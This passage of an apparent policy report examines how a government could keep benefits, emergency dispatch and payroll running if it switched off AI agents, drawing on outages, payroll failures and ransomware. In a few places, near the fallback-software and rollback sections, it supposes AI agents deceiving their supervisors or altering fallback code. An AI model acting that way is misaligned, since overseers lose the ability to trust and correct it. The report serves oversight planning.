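Baker and Yannelis studied the same shutdown with data from another banking app. According to Gelman and colleagues' summary of the study, people who had saved more in the previous nine months cut their spending less. Baker and Yannelis also looked separately at workers the government had sent home, because someone with free time can cook instead of eating out, and so may spend much less and eat just as well.

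The 2013 results are a best case for a late benefit payment. Federal workers have a steady salary, and many have a mortgage lender willing to wait. By the time the small paycheck arrived, the House of Representatives had already voted for back pay, so they also had good reason to expect the rest soon. SNAP recipients in November 2025 had no such assurance, and about 60% of Propel's respondents in December had less than $25 in cash. Steven Tadelis, one of the economists behind the 2013 study, told the Washington Examiner that the situation is different if pay is more than a couple of weeks late or never comes.

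Still, between 34% and 41% of the SNAP households in Propel's surveys also put off essential bills to buy food. In December, 31% paid their rent or mortgage late, up from 26% in August, although fewer paid their utility bills late. Requests for help avoiding eviction also rose in Cleveland, according to United Way of Greater Cleveland's *Food need is just below the surface*. A government could make it safer to put off bills by telling landlords and utilities to waive penalties for anyone whose benefits it has delayed.

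### Hospital admissions and deaths

Late payments can also make people ill. Seligman, Bolger and colleagues examined California hospital records from 2000 to 2008 in *Exhaustion Of Food Budgets At Month's End And Hospital Admissions For Hypoglycemia* (2014). Hypoglycaemia is dangerously low blood sugar, and people with diabetes risk it when they take their usual medication but eat less. Among people with low incomes, the risk of admission was 27% higher in the last week of the month than in the first. People with high incomes showed no such pattern.

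This evidence about late benefits is indirect, because people received their payments on time. But a late payment in effect extends the last week of the month. Admissions would probably stay high until the money came, and might keep rising. The increase could be smaller today than in 2008, since some newer diabetes drugs are less likely to cause low blood sugar.

Health economists writing in The Conversation describe a similar pattern in emergency rooms, where visits by people on SNAP are more likely to be for asthma, anaemia or diabetes when nearly a month has passed since their last payment. The economists think some patients spend money on food that they would otherwise have spent on inhalers or insulin. If so, part of the harm from a missed food payment will show up in the health service, where a benefits ministry is unlikely to look for it.

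Other research seems to point the opposite way. Evans and Moore (2011), in *The Short-Term Mortality Consequences of Income Receipt*, found that deaths in the United States rose just after people received Social Security payments, soldiers' wages, the 2001 tax rebates and Alaska's annual dividend from its oil wealth. The rebate evidence is especially convincing because the government sent the rebates in an order based on the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which is close to random. A likely explanation is that people who have just received money go out, travel and exert themselves more, and some have accidents or heart attacks.

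A late benefit payment mostly delays the deaths that usually follow a payment until after the money arrives, while hunger and missed medicine cause additional harm. A fall in deaths during the delay therefore doesn't mean that late payments save lives. This makes death counts a poor early warning, because they could fall in the first days of a switch-off and rise when payments resume, and a minister might misread both changes.

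### Claims that start late and benefits that people lose

In November 2025 nearly everyone eventually received the full amount of their benefits, but back payment doesn't cover the late fees, interest and missed meals that resulted from the delay. New claimants and people who drop off the rolls can end up much worse off.

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. The wait is by design, because officials first look at a full month of the claimant's income and then take up to a week to pay. Anyone who can't wait that long may ask for an advance, but repaying it reduces their later payments for months. The Trussell Trust, a charity with a large network of food banks, reported in *#5WeeksTooLong* (2019) that demand at them rose by about 30% on average in the year after Universal Credit reached an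 area. The wait is not the only possible cause, since the new benefit also changed how much people received and what they had to do to keep it.

Compared with this, a limit of one to two weeks for decisions on new claims looks strict, but it is still sensible for people with no income. Britain's experience mainly shows that a government can politically tolerate a longer delay if it offers loans, and that claimants then bear the burden.

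Of these cases, Indiana's is the most similar to a change of administrative system. From 2007 the state handed much of its welfare administration to a group of companies led by IBM, which replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online processing. The system reached about two-thirds of the state's counties before Indiana cancelled the contract. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared counties as they switched, using linked records on nearly three million recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

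Much of the loss happened when existing recipients had to prove again that they qualified. The people who lost benefits at this stage were needier than average, whereas those discouraged from applying were less needy. Medicaid enrolment stayed lower long after the state dropped the automated system.

Indiana was moving towards automation, so its experience does not directly test a move away from it. But most of the harm there came from lost documents, unfamiliar procedures and missed deadlines, and a hurried return to human staff could cause all of these. If the benefits agency with the faulty AI agents asked two million people to reapply, it might stop the wrongful refusals but still remove many disabled claimants from the rolls. The agency would do less harm if it treated everyone already approved as still eligible for several months, even though it would overpay some people.

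### Harm per day in a programme of two million people

None of these studies measured how hardship grew day by day during a delay, so the figures below are an illustration. Suppose the agency owes two million people a payment on the same Monday, and that they are about as poor as SNAP households. In the second week of a delay, 20% of them, or 400,000 people, are short of food because the payment is late. The 20% lies between the 15 and 23 percentage points that the surveys suggest for November 2025. The numbers for the other weeks are guesses.

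| Length of delay | People short of food in the latest week | Days of shortage so far |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 200,000 | 1.4 million |
| Two weeks | 400,000 | 4.2 million |
| Three weeks | 700,000 | 9.1 million |
| Four weeks | 1,000,000 | 16.1 million |

A day of shortage means one person short of food for one day. Each day of delay adds 200,000 days of shortage in the first week and a million in the fourth. Doubling the delay from one week to two triples the harm, and doubling it again multiplies the harm by almost four. If the number of people short of food stayed at 200,000, doubling the delay would only double the harm.

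The number rises because households run out of ways to cope at different times. At SNAP's rates, food for two people costs about $12 a day, so $25 in cash lasts two days. Most households then borrow from relatives, visit a food pantry or skip a bill. Friends waiting for the same payment soon have nothing to lend, and the next month's rent comes due.

The table also counts every day of shortage as equally bad, although a person's tenth day is surely worse than the first, and an eviction is worse than either. The real curve is therefore steeper than the one in the table. But the number of people in trouble would probably level off after a month or so.

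The same arithmetic shows the value of knowing who is poorest. If staff could find and pay the 200,000 people who would run short soonest, a two-week delay would cause 1.4 million days of shortage instead of 4.2 million. Paying 200,000 people at random would prevent only a tenth of the harm. To identify the poorest, the agency needs a list of people without savings or other income that it can read when the AI agents are off.

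Spreading out payment dates can also reduce the harm. If the agency paid 100,000 people a day over 20 days, instead of all two million on the first, a one-week stop would leave 700,000 people waiting. They would wait a combined 2.8 million days, compared with 14 million if everyone's payment were due at once. The relative advantage shrinks as the stop goes on. After two weeks, the totals would be 10.5 million and 28 million days. An agency could spread out its payment dates long before it had any reason to switch anything off, but it would need to move people to earlier dates or cover the extra days to avoid creating a gap like the one in 2019.

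## Finding what the services and their backups all depend on

Even with a readable list of its poorest claimants, the benefits agency can't pay them without a working link to the bank, a way to log in, and people who know how to approve a payment by hand. The fallback can fail if any one of these is missing, and the agency may not find out until it has switched off the AI.

### Comparing two lists

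An agency can look for shared dependencies by listing everything the service needs in normal operation and everything its fallback needs, then marking what appears on both lists. In the table below, the agency's fallback is for staff to pay everyone the same amount as last month.

| | Normal service | Fallback | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Live claims database, tax and employment records | Last month's payment file | The database, if it holds the only copy of the file |
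| Software | AI agents, payment system | Spreadsheet, payment system | Payment system |
| Network | Government network | Government network | Government network |
| Identity checks | Claimants' digital identity, staff log-in | Staff log-in | Staff log-in |
| Suppliers | AI company, cloud company, bank | Cloud company, bank | Cloud company, bank |
| Staff knowledge | Engineers who supervise the agents | Caseworkers who know the payment rules | Nothing, but the caseworkers may have left |

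The first version of such a table usually leaves out indirect dependencies. The payment system runs on a server, and the server needs a building with power and cooling, so the agency has to ask what each item in the table depends on. Electricity and computer networks deserve the most attention because, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes, failures often spread from them to other infrastructure.

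Suppose the normal system and the fallback are each out of action one day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both are out one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if half of each one's failures come from a network they share, both are out at least one day in 200, which is nearly twice a year.

A shared component also has to come back in time for the most urgent service that uses it. If licensing can wait a month, benefits five days and ambulance dispatch ten minutes, and all three use the same staff log-in, the log-in has to be back in less than ten minutes. Giving the dispatchers another way to get into their system is probably cheaper than making the shared log-in recover that quickly.

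The most important shared items to separate are those that the AI runs or that its supplier controls. The agency doesn't need to remove every shared item. A service and its backup can use the same bank, for example, because switching off the AI doesn't affect the bank and a second one would be expensive.

### The Daejeon data centre fire

South Korea learned about its shared dependencies when a lithium-ion battery caught fire on the evening of 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a central government data centre. According to The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025), workers were moving the batteries to the basement as a precaution against fire. The batteries were about 60 centimetres from the servers, so firefighters used water sparingly, and the fire burned for 22 hours.

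Officials first counted 647 systems out of service. The Korea Times (2025) lists 436 services for the public and 211 internal ones. The 647 included the main government portal, welfare platforms and the postal service's website. On 9 October officials raised the total to 709. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports that they could count accurately only once N-TOPS, the centre's own management system, was working again. So for up to 13 days the government didn't know exactly what it had lost, because its list of systems was offline too. An agency should keep its dependency map on paper or somewhere separate from the systems it covers.

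The fire destroyed only 96 of the first 647 systems. The other 551 had no direct damage but stopped running because they were in the same building. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 had a standby server that could take over at once, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems had one. Another 19 had storage that kept a copy of the data but could not run the service. The centre made remote backups of 352 systems, which protects the records but leaves people without the service until someone finds new machines.

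Engineers restarted the network and security equipment first, then began checking the 551 undamaged systems. By Monday evening, three days after the fire, just over 70 systems were back. The count reached 193 on 9 October, 309 on 15 October and 481 on 24 October. The last systems returned on 29 December, and the government declared the recovery complete the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. The government had expected to move the 96 destroyed systems to another centre in Daegu in about four weeks.

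The centre had graded its systems by importance, which helped somewhat. After four weeks, 85% of the systems in the top grade were running, compared with 62% of those in the lowest, but six of the 40 top-grade systems were still down, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*. The grades were also partly wrong. Some systems that mattered a great deal to people's lives came back late because they had few users and therefore a low grade, as 한 (2026) reports in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*.

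The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files. It had no outside backup because it was too large and too slow to copy. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes belonging to about 125,000 active users, according to The Asia Business Daily. The personnel ministry was especially badly affected because it had reportedly kept all its working files there instead of on its own computers. The centre's director said little else was missing apart from data from the day of the fire, which is hard to recover from backups.

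### What South Korean offices did by hand

The trade ministry lost 21 systems. It took permit applications on paper, handled electricity permits in person and reviewed exports of sensitive goods by email, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In-Person Permit Applications and Email Export Reviews*. Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, opened counters to replace 18 online services and accepted petitions by telephone. Immigration officers at the border typed in visitors' addresses by hand until the address database was restored on 29 September, according to South Korea's Ministry of Justice (2025).

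The disease control agency improvised especially well. It told doctors to report the most dangerous infections to an existing telephone hotline, and within a day it had built web forms for less urgent diseases using a commercial service from the Korean internet company Naver. The forms worked because they didn't depend on anything in Daejeon. They asked only for essentials and left out patients' names. They recorded 3,913 cases during the outage, compared with 4,098 in the official system for the same period once local offices had entered everything. Some of the difference probably came from later laboratory results.

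Other fallbacks had gaps that offices discovered only when they needed them. Officials' email was down at first, so they used private messaging apps. The fire service in Gyeonggi could still answer emergency calls but lost its system for locating callers' mobile phones and had to find a way to share the police's.

The fire was in one way a harsher test than an AI switch-off would be, because the government lost buildings and databases along with the software. But it was also milder in that the officials who took applications by hand already knew the rules, as did the IRS staff recalled in 2019.

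Since the fire, South Korea has regraded 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives instead of their number of users. Only 73 are in the top grade, including police emergency calls, customs clearance, social security and the resident register. Many services presumably need the register to check who someone is. Top-grade systems must recover within an hour and lowest-grade systems within three weeks, according to 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*. These are still only targets for many systems. Work on standby arrangements for 13 of the most important systems at Daejeon was due to start in October 2026 and finish in the first half of 2027, and other important systems there won't have full standby servers until 2028.

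### Emergency calls in Australia and Britain

People who urgently need an ambulance can't wait an hour for one, let alone three weeks. Failures at two telephone companies have shown how the public can be unable to reach an emergency service even when a backup exists.

On 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia were upgrading firewalls for Optus, an Australian mobile network. Fifteen of the 18 upgrades had gone well. Before the next one, an engineer took the firewall out of use as a precaution, which nobody had done in the previous six upgrades of that type. Ordinary calls automatically took another route, but calls to 000, the Australian emergency number, didn't. Over almost 14 hours, 455 of the 605 emergency calls from the affected areas failed, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*.

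The two companies took about 13 hours to notice the failure. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. The independent review that Optus commissioned blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineer correctly followed the procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, and that the review never explains why they chose it. The objection seems right, because Optus's own inventory listed the firewall as low risk, and more careful engineers would still have relied on that wrong information about what depended on it.

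As another fallback, a phone in Australia that can't reach its own network is supposed to make emergency calls through a competitor's. Many phones failed to do this, which TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describes as an unresolved issue. One possible cause is a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 to help a particular Google phone try again after a failed call, while other networks use 150 to 600. This change, made to fix a problem with emergency calls, may have weakened their backup.

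Information Age (2026) reports that the outage has since been linked to two deaths. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to carry emergency calls. Optus has had at least one more such failure, which blocked 46 calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026).

In Britain, BT answers all 999 calls and passes them to the police, fire or ambulance service. At 6:24 am on Sunday 25 June 2023, a faulty file on a server began to restart the call handlers' computers whenever they took a call. BT noticed much sooner than Optus but couldn't find the cause, so it tried to switch to its backup platform. The first attempt failed because the instructions were poorly written and the team didn't know the process well, and this turned a partial failure into a total one. The switch succeeded at 8:50, but the backup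 struggled with the number of calls, and normal service didn't return until 16:56.

Nearly 14,000 attempts to call 999, from more than 12,000 callers, failed that day. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had no confirmed reports of serious harm. It still fined BT £17.5 million in 2024, finding that the company lacked adequate warning systems and procedures for such a failure, and that its backup had too little capacity and functionality. The fault also stopped the relay service that people with hearing or speech difficulties use to make phone calls, so they could neither call 999 nor phone a friend to ask them to do it.

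BT had a backup, but it depended on a few people being able to follow an unfamiliar document under pressure. A list of components would have shown the backup but not that dependency. For each fallback, the map should therefore also show who switches to it, what instructions they follow and which log-in they use.

### One supplier's update, in many services at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines used by airlines, hospitals, banks and governments. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day. Alaska's state troopers warned that many emergency call centres weren't working properly, and the outage affected computerised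 dispatch in Phoenix.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed couldn't receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file. If a disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations reportedly kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

A list of what a service depends on should include anything that can halt the service, as well as everything it uses. Security software at a benefits office, for example, can have enough access to stop the machines that pay claims. An official might easily leave it off the list because no payment passes through it.

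Many customers had also tried to protect themselves by staying one version behind the latest release. That setting applied to the main program but not to this type of update, which went to everyone at once. Similarly, an AI supplier could change the model used by two agencies on the same day, even if they had separate contracts and different settings.

### Sending ambulances without a computer

Dispatchers normally use *computer-aided dispatch*, software that records calls, shows where crews are and suggests which one to send. When it fails, a control room can use paper:

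1. The person answering writes the address, telephone number and problem on a card, with the time.
2. A colleague carries the card to the dispatcher for that part of the city.
3. The dispatcher checks a board that shows which crews are free, and chooses one with the help of a map or a printed plan.
4. The dispatcher sends the crew by radio and writes on the card when it leaves, arrives and becomes free.
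5. Staff type the cards into the computer once it works again.

The London Ambulance Service worked in much this way until 1992, using a conveyor belt to move the forms, and aimed to send a crew within about three minutes of a call. It went back to paper that autumn when a new computer system collapsed soon after its launch, and again for almost five hours on New Year's night in 2017, one of its busiest nights of the year.

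Manual dispatch is possible, but it is slower and loses information. Callers who don't know where they are take longer to find without automatic location. Dispatchers have to remember when several cards describe the same crash, and they get no warning that an address has had a violent incident before. The room also needs more people than usual, because someone has to carry the cards and update the board.

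Staffing is the main difficulty if AI runs dispatch. In London, the staff who switched to pen and paper were already in the room choosing which crews to send. If AI answered the calls and assigned the crews, a control room might have only two supervisors on duty at night. Dispatch can be interrupted for only minutes, so calling in others from home would take too long. Managers could bring them in before a planned switch-off, but an emergency switch-off would require enough qualified staff on every shift, and employing them would remove much of the financial reason for using AI.

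### What AI adds to the map

In all these cases, the backup failed because it was missing, broken or too small. When a government switches off an AI system it distrusts, a working backup might still be unusable, for example because it runs on the same model. The agency should therefore check, for each item on the backup's list of dependencies, whether it would still run and whether the reason for the switch-off would also apply to it.

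A government may not be able to find out what its services and their backups all depend on. Thapa and colleagues describe a shared model as a common weakness across otherwise separate organisations, and they consider the tools for listing an AI system's components immature. Such a list would have to include the documents the system consults and the channel that delivers its updates. Staff may also use unapproved AI tools, which then appear on no list. Evidence that AI failures spread between sectors is still thin, though. Thapa and colleagues classed only 23 of the 226 works in their review as bearing on the question.

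If one model serves many agencies, the agencies may also have to compete for the same backup staff. Suppose benefits, tax, licensing and customs each plan to call on the same 5,000 retired officials and temporary workers. The government would appear to have 20,000 reserves, but only 5,000 people would be available if it had to switch off the model everywhere on the same day. Each agency's plan would pass an audit on its own, so somebody has to compare the plans to find the overlap.

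Fallback software is also likely to depend on the AI agents. An agency that uses agents will probably have them write and maintain its emergency payment program too. A fault or deliberate change in the agents could then affect the program long before anyone needs it. Banning AI-written code from fallbacks would be safest, but it may soon be impractical. The agency could instead keep the program short enough for two people to read in a day, compare its results with past payments, and store a copy that the agents can't alter. A second AI model could help with the review, although it might miss the same errors.

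The hardest dependency to see may be in the records. An agent can leave a complete file that a caseworker can't use, for instance if the reason for a decision refers to a score that only the model can calculate, or if a claimant's appeal deadline appears only in the agent's own notes. A backup of the file has the same problem. Every night, the agency could export a plain list of each claimant's name, bank details, last lawful payment, other income and next deadline to storage outside the agents' control.

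The agency could also test the records directly by giving caseworkers 100 randomly chosen files with the agents switched off and counting how many they can decide. If they can decide 60, the agency has no fallback for roughly 800,000 of its two million claimants except repeating the last payment.

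## Checking whether the previous system can be brought back

If a benefits agency's caseworkers can't work from the AI agents' files, the agency might hope to return to the system it used before. Canada's federal government faced a similar choice over its payroll. In 2016 it replaced the system that paid 290,000 public servants with one called Phoenix, which soon paid tens of thousands of them wrongly. The responsible minister was told that the government could not go back to the old system. Phoenix is conventional software rather than AI, but a payroll resembles a benefits system because both apply complicated rules to many people who need their money on a fixed date.

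### How Canada replaced its payroll

The government had good reason to replace the old system, which was over 40 years old. Officials told MPs in July 2016 that it contained more than 1,000 workarounds and patches, and that specialists who knew its technology were disappearing (House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2016). A failure in 2003 had affected the pay of 4,000 people, and a worse one might have disrupted payments for months.

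It also hoped to save C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisers, who process changes in people's pay and correct errors. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how 46 departments handed this work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, between 2012 and early 2016. The departments cut about 1,200 positions and the centre created 550, including 460 for advisers. Many experienced advisers didn't move there. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files each. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected each adviser to handle 200 at the new centre and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 they were handling about 150 each, so the centre could handle 69,000 files in total. It already had 92,000 and was due to receive 92,000 more.

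Phoenix itself had fewer functions than planned. IBM, which built it from commercial payroll software, estimated in 2012 that it would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed over 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. They also cut the gap between the two launches from seven months to two. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because of major defects. In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives didn't consider this advice before the launch.

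Phoenix went live for 120,000 people in 34 departments on 24 February 2016, and for 170,000 people in the other 67 on 21 April. By July about 80,000 employees were waiting for overtime, pay for temporary promotions or other adjustments, and 720 had reported receiving no pay at all. A year later, overpayments and underpayments totalling over $520 million were outstanding.

### Who decided that there was no way back

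Judy Foote, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates in September 2016 that she had asked whether the government could return to the old system. The answer was no, because the government had let 700 advisers go and changed its systems. She had also heard that it couldn't run two systems at once. When an MP asked whether the person who told her this would be held accountable, she said the responsibility was hers.

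Gavin Liddy, a senior official in her department, had given MPs some of the reasons in July. If someone moved between departments that used different systems, their pay file couldn't be transferred. The advisers were also all working on Phoenix or preparing to switch to it. He thought that after the January decision to launch, only a catastrophic software fault could have justified stopping the second stage.

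Another minister, Scott Brison, went further in 2017, saying of the moment of launch, "We did not have a legacy system" (openparliament.ca, 2017). This can't be literally true, because the old system was still paying 170,000 people until the second launch. Liddy said at another hearing that launching in two stages had given the government a chance to keep the old system going at first (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #62 for Government Operations and Estimates*). In January 2016, officials had warned senior colleagues of "a lack of money and pay advisors" to keep it running longer, which implies that doing so would have been costly but possible.

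Most of the people who ruled out a return were thus running the project. Their contingency plan, which they finished less than two weeks before the launch and never tested, kept Phoenix operating in all but one of its scenarios. The department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, later accepted in *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026) that weak rollback plans left "no viable path to revert". The 2018 audit and an independent study, Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, cover events only up to April 2016, so neither tested whether a return was possible after that.

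The best time to go back to the old system was before the second launch, but officials didn't realise how badly Phoenix was doing. The Auditor General later calculated that about 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016. At the time, the department was counting complaints, and in May it told Foote that only 77 were unresolved. Its telephone lines couldn't handle all the calls, so many complaints never reached it. Overtime had often taken eight to twelve weeks to arrive under the old system, so employees had little reason to worry if it was missing during the eight weeks between the launches. Staff had begun converting data for the second launch at the start of April.

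### What a return would have needed

The software was the easiest part. It was fragile, but it worked until 21 April, and it could presumably have been restarted a few weeks later if nobody had dismantled it.

Moving the data back would have been harder. Departments had warned in January 2016 that errors in the data transferred from the old system to Phoenix put hundreds of employees at risk of wrong or missing pay. A return would have required converting the data again, this time from Phoenix to the old system, including the records of everyone the government had hired, promoted or transferred since the launch, and this work would have grown with every pay period.

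More than 30 personnel systems also exchanged data with Phoenix, in different ways. In the departments that launched first, staff had typed information into both the personnel and payroll systems before Phoenix, but now it passed directly from the first to the second. These departments could have gone back to typing it twice, with more errors, but they would have needed the people the government had let go.

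A shortage of staff was therefore the main obstacle, though not in every department. Marie Lemay, the department's top official, said that pay staff for the 46 centralised departments had fallen from about 1,250 to 550, while the other 55 departments had kept their advisers, according to openparliament.ca. Those 55 had about 800 advisers for roughly 106,000 employees, and all 55 joined Phoenix in the second launch. They could probably have carried on much as before if the government had cancelled that launch. New advisers for the centralised departments needed two years of training, but the government found about 220 people for temporary pay offices by September 2016, partly because unions helped it rehire former advisers.

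Pay rules were less of an obstacle. The old system and its advisers had handled about 80,000 of them, as the union president Sharon DeSousa pointed out in Policy Options (2024). Someone would still have had to add each new pay agreement to the old system, so this task too would have grown over time.

A partial return was probably possible until early April 2016, at considerable cost. By September, a full return within weeks was probably impossible, though a gradual one over a year or two might still have been feasible. However, Lemay said that 82% of the overdue transactions predated Phoenix, which suggests that the centre in Miramichi would have struggled even with the old software.

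Keeping the new system also looked much cheaper than it was. In July 2016 officials put the cost of temporary offices and similar measures at $15–20 million, and in September Foote expected to spend about $50 million. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later estimated $2.2 billion in unplanned spending. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at about $5.1 billion. Returning to the old system would probably have cost less, although Canada would still have needed a new payroll system eventually.

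### Phoenix and its replacement in 2026

Canada still uses Phoenix. On 30 September 2025, the pay centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 employees, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). About two-thirds of them were over a year old, and 7% were over six years old. The backlog had fallen from a peak of 447,080 transactions, but the department was going to miss its target of clearing those older than a year by March 2026.

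The replacement is Dayforce, a commercial personnel and payroll system. It is expected to cost over $4.2 billion, not counting important costs that departments will bear themselves. Three organisations are due to switch in 2027. The department originally planned to move everyone by 2034. In January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long. The government hasn't agreed simpler pay rules with the unions, so it is paying for additions to Dayforce that can handle the existing rules.

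Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, warned MPs that unresolved errors could pass into Dayforce and undermine it from the start (Hogan (2026), in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*). If Phoenix has the wrong salary for someone and staff copy it across, Dayforce will use it to calculate every later payment. The department plans to compare pay from the two systems over several pay periods before each switch. This should reveal calculation mistakes, but not a wrong salary copied from Phoenix, because both systems would then produce the same wrong pay.

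This time the department is designing a way to return to the old system. Departments will move in four waves over four years, so Phoenix and Dayforce will run side by side, which officials had told Foote was impossible in 2016. The need to shorten the schedule suggests that the officials' worries about running two systems had some basis, but the government now evidently thinks a single switch is riskier. However, the fallback for Dayforce will be Phoenix, with whatever is left of its backlog. The union PIPSC's *Government moves forward with Dayforce* also reports that a feasibility study rated the government's ability to operate the new system "insufficient".

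### Payroll failures in Queensland and California

Queensland's health department in Australia had a similar experience in 2010. It replaced a payroll system that the supplier no longer supported, and the new one paid thousands of hospital staff too little, too much or nothing. The department also kept the new system and hired hundreds more people to make it work, at an expected cost of about A$1.2 billion over several years. Governments are most likely to replace systems that are no longer supported, and these make poor fallbacks. When a Canadian MP asked in July 2016 about Queensland's lawsuit against IBM, which had also built Queensland's system, an official said he wasn't aware of the company's experience elsewhere.

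California did manage to return to its old payroll system. In June 2012 the State Controller's Office moved its own staff, fewer than 1% of the state's employees, to a new system, while the old one continued to pay everyone else. After eight months of errors, the controller ended the supplier's contract and moved the office's staff back. The state had spent roughly $250 million on the project and still had an ageing system to replace, but it had avoided moving some 240,000 people to a payroll system that didn't work.

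This was a small trial alongside the old system. *Parallel running* in the strict sense means both systems process the same cases for a time, so that staff can compare the results and either system can take over. It costs more but can reveal errors that nobody has complained about. California's approach was enough to allow a return because payroll staff were still using the old software and connections every day.

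### Conditions for rollback

An agency can use the following checklist before it replaces a system, and again before each later step.

| Part | Condition for rollback | Sign that the point of no return is near |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The old system still runs, and someone can repair it. | The supplier ends support, or the last specialists leave. |
| Data | Staff can convert cases changed since the launch back to the old format. | Nobody has tried this with real cases. |
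| Interfaces | Banks, other agencies and the public can still use the old connections or forms. | Partners start to close them. |
| Staff | Enough trained people can return within the tolerable interruption. | Layoff notices go out before the new system has passed its tests. |
| Rules | The old system can apply the current law. | New rules go only into the new system. |
| Time | The old system stays available for longer than serious faults take to appear. | The next group switches before anyone has checked the first group's results. |
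| Decision | A named official can order a return and has money for it. | Every contingency plan assumes that the new system keeps running. |

These conditions can fail at different times, and a full rollback becomes impossible as soon as one essential condition fails. In Canada, the centralised departments had lost their advisers before Phoenix issued any payments, but the old software remained usable until the second launch. An agency that checked only the software would have wrongly concluded that a full rollback was still possible.

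The best test is to move some people back to the old system temporarily. The agency could do this for 500 randomly chosen people for one payment, then count how many receive the right amount on time. It should repeat the trial after each major change in the law or the data, because an earlier success is weak evidence that the old system still works.

### When the previous system was people

If AI agents replaced the caseworkers years ago, finding staff will be even harder than in Canada, which could still rehire advisers who had left recently. The rules might also become a much bigger obstacle. When people decide claims, the rules can only be so complicated. AI agents could remove that limit, and a legislature might then create benefits with thousands of exceptions or amounts that change every week. Staff couldn't apply such rules even if the agency rehired all of them. Before a new rule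 takes effect, the agency should check that a trained person could apply it by hand in a reasonable time, or write a simpler version for use during a switch-off.

The results of parallel running are also harder to interpret. A salary is usually either right or wrong, but two careful caseworkers can disagree about whether someone is too disabled to work. If the agents and the staff reach different decisions on 15% of claims, the agents may be worse, better or just different. The agency could ask experienced reviewers to judge the disputed claims without telling them who made which decision. Some caseworkers should also start from the claimants' original documents, because staff who rely on the agents' summaries may repeat the agents' mistakes.

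A cheaper arrangement would be for one office to permanently decide 5% of claims without the AI agents. For an agency with two million claimants, that is about 100,000 people. The office couldn't take over the remaining claims quickly, since it would have to grow twentyfold. But it would keep the old forms, software and connections in use, and its staff would notice when a new rule was too complicated for people to apply and could train others.

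Canada could have taken a year to return to its old payroll system because Phoenix, despite its errors, still sent most people their basic pay. A benefits agency could likewise keep its AI agents running during a rollback if they are merely slow or error-prone. If it suspects that someone has tampered with them, or that they are deceiving their supervisors, it can't leave them in charge for the year it takes to rehire caseworkers. It would need another fallback for that year, even if a full rollback were eventually possible.

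## Running hospitals and city governments on paper

An agency that needs a year to rebuild its old system also needs a way to operate in the meantime, and the simplest fallback is pen and paper. Ransomware attacks show how much work can be done on paper. In these attacks, criminals use malicious software to scramble an organisation's files, then demand money for the key to unscramble them. The attacks have forced hospitals, cities and an entire national health service to work without computers, with no notice and sometimes for months.

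### Why victims switch off their own computers

The software often damages only some of an organisation's machines, but the organisation turns off the others because it can't tell which ones the attackers control and the damage could spread. Before anyone can use a machine again, technicians have to check that it is clean and unscramble its files or restore them from a backup. The outage can therefore last weeks, even if the attack took only a few hours.

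Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with about 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. Early on 14 May 2021, hospitals began to report scrambled files. That day the HSE shut down all its systems and disconnected its national network from the internet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, reports that managers estimated the attack had scrambled 80% of the HSE's systems. The shutdown therefore also stopped some systems that still worked.

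Several hospitals had undamaged systems of their own. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General found in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that their main problems came from losing access to the national systems. Some hospital staff complained to PwC that the HSE had disconnected their hospitals without considering how much they depended on those systems. PwC found no evidence that anyone had agreed beforehand who could make that decision.

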